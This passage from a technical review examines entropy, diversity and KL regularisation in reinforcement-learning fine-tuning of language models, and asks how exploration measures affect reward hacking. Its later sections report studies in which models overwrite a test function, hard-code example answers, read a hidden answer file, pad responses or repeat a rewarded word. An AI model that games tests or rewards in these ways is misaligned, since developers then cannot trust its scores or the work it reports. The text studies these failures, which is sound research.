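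That row was a test of Jin and colleagues' explanation that rewarded tokens drive the collapse because most of the tokens a policy samples were already likely. Entropy dropped to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and was 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Their method adjusts the weight of the rewarded tokens to keep entropy near a target of 0.2. It had the best average in the study, 45.7%, which is 0.7 points above GRPO. Hao and colleagues propose STEER, which gives less weight to the tokens that would change entropy most, and report that it beats earlier methods on six maths and three coding benchmarks.

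The measures look worse on code than on maths. LiveCodeBench scores had a rank correlation of −0.89 with entropy, while the correlations between entropy and average accuracy on the maths benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. On code, clip-higher's gain over the untrained model was only about a quarter of GRPO's. The training included no code, so the code results measure transfer from maths and may not hold for a model trained directly on programming problems.

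*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports similar results for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. No method ranked first at both sizes and on every metric, and ranking the methods by score did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 61.0% on MATH-500 with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger. At 7 billion parameters, the full *DAPO* recipe scored highest on single answers, with 77.2%, but KL-Cov beat it on pass@64, 94.0% to 92.6%.

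In one of those runs, the 7-billion-parameter model training with Clip-Cov also collapsed, falling from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every rollout was wrong, the groups had no differences in score to learn from and Clip-Cov had hardly any tokens to act on, leaving nothing to correct the model. Clip-Cov has been stable elsewhere, though. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a model to act as an agent, describes a run in which Clip-Cov held entropy between roughly 0.73 and 0.64 after other attempts to control it had failed.

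Too much entropy is also a problem. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with the *DAPO* recipe and found that clip-higher prevented entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. Early in training, the tokens at high-entropy positions included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but between steps 80 and 200 they narrowed to stock connectives such as "so" and "let". The policy was still uncertain about its next token, but more and more of that uncertainty was about how to word the same few reasoning templates.

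*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tracks the direction of entropy change token by token, still lists how much entropy contributes to the gains from reinforcement learning as an open question. For maths with an answer check, there is better evidence that these measures widen the range of problems the model can solve at least once in many attempts. A fixed check can identify the one right answer among 64 attempts, but a reward model scoring 64 varied responses may give the highest score to the one that best exploits its errors.

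## How entropy and diversity behave under preference models and judges

### Graded scores when every answer is good

An answer check gives four correct rollouts a reward of 1 each, so their advantages are all zero. A reward model might score the same four answers 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9. The mean is 7.0 and the standard deviation is 0.07, which gives advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 (or ±1.2 with the sample standard deviation). If the four answers are equally good, these full-sized advantages come entirely from errors in the reward model.

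The same errors matter much less while the answers still differ in quality. If the scores are 9.1, 7.0, 5.0 and 2.9, the standard deviation is 2.3, and an error of 0.1 contributes about 0.04 to an advantage. Errors therefore make up a larger share of the update as the policy improves and its answers become more alike.

The effect of reward errors over a whole run depends on whether they repeat. A preference reward model is normally a fixed function, so it always gives the same response the same score. If it slightly overrates answers that open with a summary, it does so at every step, and the small effects on the policy add up. An LLM judge that samples its verdict also makes errors that vary when it scores the same response again, which are closer to coin-flip rewards.

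Judges that mark against a rubric do produce ties. Five yes-or-no criteria allow only six totals, so four good answers will often all score 5 and produce no update. But if the judge wrongly fails one answer on one criterion, the scores become 5, 5, 5 and 4, and that answer gets an advantage of −1.73.

The implications for entropy are inferred rather than measured. With an answer check, the pressure on entropy should weaken as the policy masters more prompts. With a reward model, no comparable effect would make entropy level off, though under the covariance account it could either fall or rise. A direct test would train the same policy twice, once on graded scores and once on those scores converted to pass or fail, and compare the entropy curves.

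Pass/fail scores stop producing updates only if the algorithm subtracts an average. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied a plain policy-gradient method that doesn't, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A one-layer transformer was trained to find a path between two nodes of a 100-node graph. It reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, then kept losing variety until 100 samples for a pair contained only one distinct path. Further training also lowered its accuracy on unseen pairs.

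The cause is random drift. When every answer is correct, each update raises the probability of the sampled path and lowers that of the others. A likely path is sampled more often but raised less each time, so the effects cancel on average. Each individual update still moves the policy, however, and Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's expected distance from an even spread over the correct options never shrinks. GRPO avoids this drift when an answer check passes every response in a group. By the same argument, reward model errors unrelated to a response's content should cause similar drift.

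### The policy that KL-regularised training aims for

Consistent preferences do more than drift, and with a KL penalty one can calculate where they lead. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier μ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

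$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)-\mu=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, then divides by Z, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one or a few kinds of response. Every response that the reference can produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but it guarantees very little. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses under the optimum, where Z cancels:

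$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference finds the two responses equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the optimum depends on β as follows.

| KL weight β | Odds in favour of the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 |

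GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, the lower-scoring response has a nonzero probability, but it is too small for the response to be sampled in practice.

An answer check gives two correct answers the same score, so the last term vanishes and the odds between them are the same as under the reference model for any β. If the starting model is 15 times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, the optimal policy is too. A verifiable reward therefore preserves existing imbalances among correct answers, while a reward model also introduces new ones.

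By the same formula, an unlikely response overtakes a likely one when its reward is higher by more than β times the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference. In a toy problem from GX-Chen and colleagues, one good response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a less likely one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The policy's preference should therefore switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The optimised policy did prefer the likelier response at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10. An exploit 100,000 times less likely than an ordinary good answer would need to score 0.58 points higher to overtake it at β = 0.05, but only 0.012 points higher at β = 0.001.

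GRPO weakens the KL penalty further when scores are close, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the KL term unchanged. This has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. With the standard deviation of 0.07 from the first example, *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 is equivalent to a β of about 0.003 on the raw scores.

A developer who drops the KL penalty and keeps an entropy bonus with weight α gets a different target distribution, proportional to exp(r(y)/α). It no longer includes the reference model, so a strange response is not penalized for being very unlikely under the starting model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, point out that as α approaches zero, the target puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They say this is the target of standard GRPO, which has no entropy term.

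### Whether real training reaches the optimum

Li and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence between the policy and its target. Training minimises the reverse divergence, D(policy‖target), which barely penalises a policy for missing some of the target's good responses, whereas the forward divergence, D(target‖policy), penalises this heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same target whichever divergence is minimised, so the target needs to change.

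Li and colleagues' method scored 43.9% for solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems, against 40.1% for GRPO. But it also gives the policy a new target, which spreads probability over the whole group of rollouts in proportion to their exponentiated rewards. The gain could come from that change as easily as from the direction of the divergence.

The flexibility assumption is also open to doubt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can only approximate the ideal target. Suppose one available policy gets 95% of its answers right with a wide range of solutions, while another gets 99% right with a narrow range and is 4 nats further from the starting model. The narrow policy has the higher objective when β is below 0.01, because its extra reward of 0.04 then outweighs its extra penalty. The argument concerns pass/fail rewards, but the trade-off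 would be the same with graded ones.

Verifiable rewards do lead to collapse in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of KL weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model was more likely to produce. Random drift would explain the runs that settled on 2, but the objective's optimum can't, because it never reverses the starting odds between equally rewarded answers.

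*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that mode collapse follows from maximising expected reward, and that insufficient exploration only partly explains it. If so, exploration measures can slow the collapse but can't remove its cause.

The way developers implement the KL penalty adds another complication. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared several ways of estimating it from samples. Subtracting the log-ratio of policy to reference from the reward, as PPO users commonly do, gives the right gradient on average. GRPO puts a different estimate directly into the loss, which gives a biased gradient, so a GRPO run does not optimise the objective above. (Putting the plain log-ratio into the loss is worse. Its average gradient is zero, so the penalty penalises nothing.)

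In maths training with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, GRPO's version of the penalty was stable, but the unbiased version performed better. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's penalty may approximate the forward divergence from the reference. Under their formula for that case, the odds of 10⁴³ to 1 fall to about 200 to 1, which is still a heavy concentration.

### What happens to minority preferences

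Preference models learn from people who disagree, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the optimum does to their disagreements. If a share p of annotators prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model sets the difference between their scores at log(p/(1 − p)). Putting that into the odds formula, with a reference that favours neither response, gives

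$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of annotators prefer y and β is 0.1, the policy's odds in favor of y are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so it writes the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a trivial preference, such as a 52–48 split between two synonyms, becomes odds of about 3,000 to 1.

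Their remedy starts from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards entropy, and the other, the cross-entropy, charges the policy for writing text that the reference finds unlikely. Giving them separate weights yields

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy. The exponent on annotators' preferences is now 1/α instead of 1/β. Ordinary training has α equal to β. At α = 1, and again with a neutral reference, an 80–20 split among annotators gives an 80–20 split in the policy's responses.

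Slocum and colleagues note that the usual entropy bonuses are orders of magnitude smaller than the weights they consider. If a developer with a KL weight of 0.05 adds a bonus of 0.001, a size used in maths training, α becomes 0.051 and the exponent falls from 20 to 19.6. For the 80–20 preference, the odds are then about 640 billion to 1 instead of 1.1 trillion to 1. The bonus barely changes the optimum, though it may still affect how a run gets there.

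They tested the split on Mistral-7B-Instruct with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum. When asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the ordinary DPO model kept reusing the doctor's name and the family relationship. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some of them with non-words. Setting α to twice β gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage. This setting flattens the distribution over whole responses and preserves their ranking, whereas a higher sampling temperature flattens each token choice separately. The split also improved accuracy on difficult maths problems when the model had several attempts.

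Quality still fell when α was large. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some concentration on the majority is useful because it filters out noise, as a vote does. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their dataset, and much of that disagreement was probably error. A policy that reproduced this disagreement would sometimes give the worse answer.

### Diversity measured after preference training

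The best-known measurements come from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on example summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained it using PPO, with a KL weight of 0.05, against a reward model that had learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at a temperature of 1. After PPO, the summaries contained substantially fewer distinct word sequences and were substantially closer in meaning, but there was no meaningful change in how often they contradicted each other.

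Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. Two measures showed this loss of diversity, but neither showed it when the same reward model was used to select the best of 16 samples from the supervised model. The reward model alone therefore can't explain the loss, and the PPO training must contribute.

In instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, didn't work well on longer answers. They also found that raising the KL weight reduced both the quality of responses and their diversity for a given prompt. They had no explanation for this result, which was unexpected because a larger weight should keep the policy closer to the supervised model, whose outputs were more varied.

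In a more recent comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts against a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. One run used GRPO and another used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two more runs added MARA, their own correction, to an RLOO-style algorithm, one with a reverse KL penalty and one with a forward KL penalty. MARA adjusts the rewards of all responses that score above a threshold so that the optimal policy makes them equally likely. With a reward model, the threshold is a high percentile of the scores in the batch.

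| Qwen3-1.7B, from GX-Chen and colleagues | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct word sequences | Semantic diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
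| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After ordinary training, the responses used more varied wording but were closer in meaning. The fall in semantic diversity is about twice its statistical uncertainty, so it is probably real, while the small fall in functionally distinct answers is well within its uncertainty. Anyone who tracked only word sequences would conclude that training had made the model more diverse. Kirk and colleagues found that word-sequence diversity fell, but their supervised model had started close to the maximum on that measure.

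The comparison of GRPO with RLOO is relevant to the near-ties at the start of this section. For scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, RLOO gives advantages of about +0.13, 0, 0 and −0.13, a tenth of GRPO's. Yet the two runs ended with almost identical semantic diversity, so GRPO's full-sized updates may matter less than one would expect from the algebra. This evidence is weak because the runs aren't matched: RLOO also reached a higher training reward.

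MARA increased the variety of wording, and its forward version may also have increased the number of distinct answers, but neither version restored semantic diversity. Ignoring score differences among the better responses did little harm to the training reward, and both versions scored higher than GRPO and RLOO on the second reward model.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites recent work in which some model families lost most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference training with DPO. The paper also compares how often two answers from the same model match with how often answers from two different people do. In three of four small instruction-tuned models, answers to survey questions matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. On programming problems, a similar measure of program structure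 ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

They also cite a finding that annotators tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternative is equally correct. If the reward model learns this preference and adds γ log π_ref(y) to its scores, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + γ/β. With γ equal to β, a response that is 10 times as likely as another under the reference becomes 100 times as likely, even if the two are equally good. Early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference, the same preference gives the highest scores to responses that are already likely, which lowers entropy according to the covariance account. Both effects follow from the algebra and would need testing in a real run.

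### Varied wording, identical answers

The results for word sequences and meaning show why token entropy can be a poor measure of response diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured variety separately in a model's next-token predictions and in its finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

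The entropy of whole responses splits into two parts. If Z is the form of a response, such as its structure or line of argument, and Y is its full text, then

$$H(Y)=H(Z)+\mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(Y\mid Z)\big]$$

A policy that chooses evenly among four forms, with two equally likely wordings for each, has eight equally likely responses and an entropy of 2.08 nats. A policy that always uses the form its judge scores highest, but words it in eight equally likely ways, has the same entropy. Clip-higher and the usual entropy bonus act on individual token choices and don't distinguish between forms. They could keep the second policy's entropy at 2.08 nats indefinitely without restoring the other three forms.

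*Not All Entropy Is Equal* applies this split to maths solutions and also separates entropy by outcome. If p is the share of responses that pass the answer check and h(p) is the entropy of passing or failing, then

$$H(Y)=h(p)+p\,H(Y\mid\text{pass})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{fail})$$

Suppose a policy is right half the time, choosing evenly among 8 responses when it is right and among 32 when it is wrong. Its entropy is 3.47 nats. If training removes only the wrong responses, entropy falls by 40%, to 2.08 nats, even though the policy still chooses evenly among the same 8 right responses.

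The study trained models of two sizes with six algorithms each. In all 12 cases, token entropy was higher on failed attempts than on successful ones. When the comparison was limited to questions with enough attempts of both kinds, the difference was statistically clear in 10 cases. A measure that keeps average entropy high may therefore be preserving the policy's uncertainty in its failures. Training also reduced useful variety, as correct solutions covered a narrower range of strategies than before in every model with enough data to judge. Each setting had only one run, so the results are better evidence for this general pattern than for which algorithm is best.

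All these experiments used an answer check, and a learned reward makes it harder to split responses by outcome. If a judge score above some threshold counted as passing, responses that exploit the judge would count as successes, and a policy that had found many different exploits would appear to have a healthy variety of good answers. Splitting the responses by a gold reward as well would avoid this mistake. If the group with high judge scores and low gold scores grows as a share of responses, or its entropy rises, the policy is finding or spreading exploits, even if average token entropy hasn't changed.

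## The case that these measures speed up the discovery of exploits

Training can't reward an exploit that no rollout contains, so the case against exploration measures begins with the odds of sampling one. Suppose each rollout has a 0.001 chance of containing a certain exploit. A step of 512 rollouts then contains it at least once 40% of the time, because

$$1-(1-0.001)^{512}\approx0.40$$

If an exploration measure doubles the chance per rollout to 0.002, the figure rises to 64%.

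For an exploit as common as this one, the doubling hardly matters. It cuts the average wait from 2.5 steps to 1.6, but even without it the policy has a 99% chance of producing the exploit within ten steps. An exploration measure makes the most difference to exploits that an ordinary run would probably never find. A run of 100 such steps samples 51,200 rollouts, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout has about a 5% chance of appearing. Doubling the chance per rollout raises that to almost 10%.

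The gain is larger when an exploit requires several unusual tokens, because their probabilities multiply. If a measure doubles the probability of each of three unusual tokens, the whole sequence becomes eight times as likely, and the one-in-a-million exploit has a 34% chance of appearing during the run. If entropy collapse instead makes each of the three tokens ten times less likely, the sequence becomes a thousand times less likely, and the policy nearly stops producing anything unusual, good or bad.

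These figures apply only if the measure raises the probability of the exploit itself. It may not, since a policy can choose its adjectives more randomly without becoming more likely to flatter the judge. Clip-higher also affects discovery only indirectly, by keeping the policy from narrowing before the exploit appears.

### How fast an exploit can spread

Once a rollout containing the exploit has scored well, the upper clip limits how much training can raise the probability of its tokens in one batch. Suppose the exploit is a single token that starts at probability p₀, appears in every batch and rises exactly to its limit each time. The number of batches it needs to reach p₁ is

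$$n=\frac{\log(p_1/p_0)}{\log(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})}$$

Raising an exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 35 batches with a clipping limit of 0.2 and 26 with clip-higher's 0.28. If nothing else slowed the rise, clip-higher would cut the time by about a quarter.

Something other than the clip usually holds a rare exploit back. If the exploit has a probability of 0.001 per rollout, 60% of batches with 512 rollouts contain no example of it. It earns no reward in those batches, and updates aimed at other tokens may lower its probability. With a small learning rate, the token's probability may never get near the clip limit, and with only one update per batch, the clip has no effect.

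Most exploits also take more than one token. Each token has its own limit, so the probability of a phrase can grow faster than that of a single token. Three tokens at 0.1 each start with a joint probability of 0.001, the same as before, but it can reach 0.5 in 12 batches with the tighter limit and 9 with the looser one. The looser limit still saves about a quarter of the time, but that is now only three batches.

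The calculation applies poorly to padding, the standard exploit. A policy writes longer answers by choosing to continue at points where it might have stopped. If continuing already has a probability of 0.9, the upper clip never restricts it. Training can also lengthen answers by penalising short ones, which makes the end-of-answer token less likely, but the lower clip limits that decrease. Clip-higher might still help raise the probability of the unlikely words that open an extra paragraph. Overall, it would probably do more for an exploit that depends on a rare phrase than for padding.

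Even without training, language models can also take longer to find a hack than to repeat it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and access to a file system containing the hidden answer. The models often needed several games before they read the answer file, but a model that had read it once almost always did so again. Because no weights changed, the clip and the entropy bonus played no part, and the result is at most a hint that the first success is the slow part.

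### More rollouts bring hacking forward

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest experiment on the timing of hacking. The researchers ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and a reward they had deliberately made exploitable. In most runs, they told the policy in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but did not show it the function. The policy could write its own version, and the scoring code would then run that version and give the full reward if it passed. In 20 runs, a program that passed the examples printed in the problem also earned the full reward, so the policy could hard-code those answers.

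Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. They compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt with the same starting policy and found that onset could come earlier with more rollouts. They attribute this to a larger sample being more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces.

Sampling more rollouts has an effect fairly close to the one attributed to exploration measures. When an exploit's probability is small, the chance of discovering it depends on that probability multiplied by the number of rollouts, so quadrupling the rollouts raises the chance as much as making the exploit four times as likely. Each step used 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raised the total from 256 to 1,024. For an exploit with a probability of 0.001, that raises the chance that it appears at least once in a step from 23% to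 64%.

Larger groups also strengthen amplification, however, because of how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of G rollouts, a single high scorer among otherwise equal rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 rollouts and 7.94 for 64. If an exploit has a small probability p, the chance that a group contains it is about Gp, and its contribution to the group's average update is √(G − 1)/G. The expected push towards the exploit is then

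$$Gp\times\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}=p\sqrt{G-1}$$

Going from 16 rollouts to 64 roughly doubles this push, even though the algorithm averages over the group. The earlier onset could come from finding the hack sooner, reinforcing it more strongly, or both. Varying the number of prompts per step while keeping the group size fixed would help separate the two effects.

How often a policy hacked before training did not determine how soon it reached the threshold. Some policies that hacked more often took longer, and some that hardly hacked at all got there quickly. In the runs with visible examples, the most common way to pass only those examples was to write an incorrect program that happened to fit them. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually took over, so anyone predicting the dominant exploit from counts at the start of training would have picked the wrong one. This is the best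 support in the study for worrying about rare exploits in the tail of the distribution.

The hack didn't need to appear on every problem, because reinforcing it on one prompt could make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a simulator fitted to their runs. One of the three most influential prompts was a grid-colouring problem, for which a rollout returned ready-made answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. If such effects are common, the chance of discovery depends on the most exploitable prompt in the training set, and an average over all prompts will understate it.

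The study did not vary clip-higher, an entropy bonus or any other measure aimed at entropy, but its sampling settings suggest one way that entropy could matter. The temperature was 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, and top-p was 0.95, which limits sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.95. At a position with only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, applying the temperature first raises the likelier token to about 0.96. That exceeds 0.95, so the policy never samples the other token. If the second token starts at 0.12 instead, it stays in the set and appears about once in 18 samples. An entropy bonus acts on the whole distribution, including tokens that the policy never samples, so it could raise the second token from 0.10 to 0.12. An exploit that depends on that token could then go from impossible to fairly common.

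A more serious objection is that these were loopholes in a fixed scoring procedure, whereas a reward model's errors are usually a matter of degree. In the `run_tests()` runs, a correct solution and a successful hack both earned the full reward, so a hack gained no advantage in a group where every other rollout was correct. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is why hacking began earlier when training started with the easy problems. The hard problems were grouped at the end, when few rollouts were correct.

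A learned reward might offer less protection of this kind, because an exploit can still outscore the rest of its group when every response is good. But an exploit that adds a little to a noisy score gives a much weaker signal than a hack that raises a failing response to full marks. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so the timings in *SimHack* don't transfer directly to learned rewards, though the sampling argument should.

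The learning rate may also have mattered more than the clip. When the learning rate was cut from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, both the simulator and a set of five real runs predicted the median onset of further runs with no error. Deng and colleagues record a run's last step as its onset if it never reaches the threshold, so the zero error probably means that hacking took over in few or none of the runs.

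For the other recipes, the onset of hacking depended heavily on chance. Using five real runs to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of 24% across all eight recipes in the main comparison, including the one with no error. If someone runs clip-higher once and the ordinary clip once, and hacking starts 20% earlier in one run, the difference is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of clip-higher.

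### A planted reward for the word "absolutely"

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested amplification against an actual preference model. They used GRPO to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on everyday user requests and scored the responses with a Skywork reward model. One version wrote out its reasoning before answering and the other answered directly. They then planted an exploit by adding 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward, whenever a response contained the word "absolutely".

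| Training step | Rollouts with "absolutely", no reasoning | Rollouts with "absolutely", with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering exploit a hackable reward sooner than models that don't, although both end up exploiting it almost all the time.

Both policies already used the word when training began. Each step had 512 rollouts (64 prompts with 8 rollouts each), so even at a starting rate of 1%, the word appeared in about five of them. The experiment therefore tests how quickly an available exploit spreads, not how quickly a policy discovers one. As in *SimHack*, the starting frequency was a poor predictor of that speed, since the exploit spread more slowly in the policy that began with three times as many examples.

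Once the word was no longer rare, it spread at about the same speed in both runs. Its frequency rose from 15% to 96% between steps 40 and 70 with reasoning, and from 19% to 95% between steps 70 and 100 without it. The two runs look like the same curve shifted by about 30 steps, and the whole difference arose in the early period, when the word was still rare. If exploration measures speed up hacking against a learned reward, one would expect to see the effect in this early period.

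It is unclear why reasoning should shorten that period. The reasoning varies from one rollout to the next and might make the answers vary more too, which would make it a kind of exploration measure. But Bhaskar and colleagues compared two types of model and did not vary entropy within either. The two also had different supervised training, because the researchers removed the reasoning from the direct-answer model's training examples. The table seems to describe one run of each, and onset varied so much between identical runs in *SimHack* that some of the 30-step gap may be chance.

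The growth rate is also a reason to doubt that the clip was the main limit on the word's spread. Between steps 0 and 40, the word's frequency in the reasoning model grew by about 7% per step. If it had grown by 20% in every batch, it would have gone from 1% to 15% in 15 batches. (A word's frequency across whole responses isn't the same as a token's probability, but the two grow at similar rates while both are small.) Bhaskar and colleagues describe the same 100 steps as both training steps and gradient steps, which suggests one update per batch. In that case the clip had no effect, and raising its upper limit to 0.28 would not have changed the result.

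Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for hacking that nobody had planted, by measuring how four habits changed between supervised training and the end of reinforcement learning. Responses grew by about the same amount in both models, 170 words with reasoning and 166 without. The direct-answer model added 6.8 bullet points per response, and the reasoning model added 3.1. The share of responses ending with an offer to keep the user talking rose by 23 percentage points in the reasoning model and 18 in the direct-answer model, and the share praising their own answer rose by 22 and 11 points. So the model that took up the planted exploit sooner hacked more in some respects and less in others, and some of the exploits it favoured would be harder to spot with a simple count.

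### Clip range and old samples in *ODIN*

Of these studies, only *ODIN* varied the clip range when training against a preference model. The researchers started both the policy and the reward model from Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and trained the reward model on 22,065 human comparisons. They ran PPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and also tried several learning rates and KL weights. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the starting model's answers.

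GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so the exploit under study would have raised a plain win rate. *ODIN* instead plots the best win score that any run reached at each average response length. The win score is 50 plus the difference between the percentages of wins and losses, so the 2.5-point advantage of smaller values of ε corresponds to a net gain of seven or eight prompts out of 300. When the runs also capped the reward, ε values of 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2, which is hard to explain except as noise or an interaction with the cap.

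This is modest evidence that a looser clip encourages hacking, but ε set both the upper and lower limits. If padding spreads partly because training makes the end of an answer less likely, the lower limit could account for the benefit. Raising only the upper limit and keeping the lower one at 0.2 might then not increase length. The setting of 0.4 is also well above clip-higher's usual 0.28.

A related sweep varied the age of the samples. Each update used 32 responses, but the policy generated 32, 64 or 256 at a time. With 32, every update used fresh samples. With 256, the policy went through eight updates before it sampled again, so seven of the eight used responses from an earlier version of the policy. The researchers found that older samples increased hacking. Runs with older samples were more likely to produce long responses, and their win scores near the starting model's length were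 lower than those of runs with fresh samples. The researchers had expected the opposite, since an earlier policy should have less bad behavior to reinforce.

Every run made about 700 updates, so extra training can't explain the result. The clip never took effect in the runs that did best, because they made only one update per batch. Controlling how often the policy samples may therefore reduce length hacking more than limiting how far each token's probability can move.

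The same sweep may also be evidence against this case. It measured length and win score but not entropy. In Jin and colleagues' maths runs with the ordinary clip, several updates per batch lowered entropy much further than one did. If the same happened in this sweep, the runs that hacked more had the lowest entropy, which is the opposite of what the case against exploration measures predicts.

### When the exploration bonus is itself the exploit

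Unlike clip-higher, other exploration measures add a bonus to the reward, and a policy can exploit that bonus directly even if the reward model has no errors. The entropy bonus, for example, also rewards irrelevant uncertainty. Bonuses for whole responses were meant to be more selective about what they reward, but they have weaknesses too.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, reward each solution to a maths problem for differing from the others in its group. One version of the bonus is larger when a response shares fewer word sequences with the others. Another is the share of a response's formulas that appear nowhere else in the group. When the researchers gave the bonus to every response, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply, because long responses earned higher diversity scores.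 A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy was still poor.

A smaller bonus would not necessarily have helped, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. On a problem that the policy can't solve, the answers' rewards differ only in the diversity bonus, so even a tiny bonus produces full-sized advantages.

Hu and colleagues present a proof that their bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. The proof relies on rewarding each token for the change in diversity, a standard technique called potential-based reward shaping. But apart from a discount factor, these rewards add up to the full response's final diversity score, so two correct answers can receive different totals. The guarantee would hold only if the diversity term dropped to zero once the response was complete, and in practice the protection came from something other than this guarantee.

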